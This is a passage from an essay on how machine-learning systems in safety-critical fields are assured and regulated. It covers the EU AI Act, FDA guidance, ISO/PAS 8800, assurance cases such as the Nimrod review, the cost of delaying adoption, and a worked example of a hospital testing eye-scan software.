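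The EU's AI Act is much less specific. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. In the instructions for use, providers must state the accuracy levels and the measures they used. The article gives no minimum figure, and Levy and Perl note that it doesn't say what form the evidence should take. A vendor that reported only average confidence would not be reporting accuracy.

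Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the deadlines for high-risk systems are now 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2028 for the rest (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The amendments kept the law's main provisions, according to a European Parliament press release on the vote (*AI Act*, 2026). For aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

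In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends testing on data independent of the training data, reporting results for relevant patient groups, and giving confidence intervals. Those intervals describe the statistical uncertainty in a measured error rate and are unrelated to the model's own scores. Separate guidance that the agency finalised in December 2024 lets manufacturers get planned updates authorised in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. The eye hospital's vendor could use it to avoid the problem seen with Transpara, where a new version changed which women received the highest score.

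For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. Under it, developers should derive the AI component's requirements from the vehicle's safety needs, manage data throughout the component's life, and present an assurance argument with supporting evidence. A confidence measure could support part of that argument but could not replace it.

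### Rationalising a decision already made

The people who write assurance cases often want the system approved. The best-known failure of an assurance case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case, completed not long before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

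An assurance case can give false comfort, just as a high confidence score can. Some methods try to fix this by calculating a number for people's confidence in an assurance case. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They showed that the methods can give implausible results and found little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice.

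Defenders of assurance cases reply that a written argument at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. A sceptical reader of the hospital's case could ask why it excludes a third camera, or who confirmed the diagnoses. A brochure with the figure "98% confidence" gives that reader much less to question, although someone also used judgement in choosing the data behind it.

This reply works only if an independent person looks for faults and the author can't adjust the criteria to suit the results. EASA gives similar advice on checking whether data are representative. It says applicants should decide what they require of a checking method before they choose one, to avoid confirmation bias and justification after the fact. The hospital could do the same by recording its limit of 1 in 200 before the test and asking a doctor with no stake in the purchase to look for cases that the software gets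 wrong. These precautions are sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how much they reduce accidents.

### The cost of waiting

Another objection is that strict requirements can keep out systems that are safer than people. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the AI Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and considers the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic. This objection is strongest where the existing service does a lot of harm. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing self-driving cars on the roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they modelled.

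The hospital could face the same choice. Suppose its specialists miss 10% of diseased eyes and the software would miss 6% if it read every scan. With 2,000 diseased eyes a year, the software would miss 80 fewer. A hospital that insisted on a limit of 1 in 200 would reject the software and keep a service that misses more disease.

AMLAS doesn't require such a limit. Hawkins and colleagues list the performance of an existing system as one basis for deciding what risk is acceptable, and in their cancer screening example they consider how well human experts perform. The hospital could instead claim that the software misses fewer diseased eyes than its specialists do.

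It would still need evidence for that claim, because the 6% may come from the vendor's clinics. Suppose the software would miss 25% of diseased eyes with the hospital's cameras, which is 300 more a year than the specialists miss. Using it untested would then be worthwhile, on average, only if the chance of this were below 80/380, or 21%.

A short test would do much less harm than either mistake. The hospital could run the software in the background on its next 100 diseased eyes while specialists continue to make the decisions. It would expect about 6 misses if the vendor's figure holds and 25 if it doesn't, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large. Reaching 100 cases would take under three weeks, and if the software is as good as the vendor says, that delay would lead to about four extra misses. Confirming the diagnoses might take longer.

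Kalra and Groves' policy also depends on evidence, because someone has to show that the cars are 10% safer. Showing this for deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving or more. The case for an early start is strongest when a developer can begin on a small scale, measure the harm quickly and stop if the results are bad. EASA (2026) likewise argues for proportionate requirements in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone checks its outputs fully and independently, but if people rely on it without such checks, it should meet a standard that reflects the risk.

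### Understanding a system or trusting its record

Researchers also disagree about whether good performance is enough or whether engineers need to understand how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a tradition in which engineers need near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. They consider this infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems that engineers can analyse fully.

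Levy and Perl, who are closer to the other side, want standards that specify what a system must be shown to do rather than how its developer must build it. Medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it reduces pain, and the MASAI trial supports using Transpara but doesn't show how the software assigns its scores.

Neither approach is safe by itself. Levy and Perl note that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed under aviation's main software standard, which requires developers to trace and test every requirement. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software did what its specification required. The specification allowed a single faulty sensor to make the software push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Detailed knowledge of the code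 did not prevent the crashes, because the specification relied on a mistaken assumption about the sensor and the pilots.

A good record can also mislead, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did. A record covers only the conditions and the version of the system that produced it, and it may be too short to include the worst accidents. These limits matter more when the acceptable failure rate is lower. The eye hospital can count missed diagnoses within months, so it can rely mainly on performance without understanding the network. The argument for simple, well-understood guards is much stronger when the acceptable rate is one failure in a billion hours, because nobody can measure a rate that low before a system enters service.

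A guard is harder to build when it needs perception. A simple program can stop a car from exceeding a speed limit, but a program that stops it from hitting pedestrians has to detect them first, probably with another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and accept that such systems need both approaches. They suggest using several different perception components and restricting each to a narrow set of conditions, so that each needs less trust.
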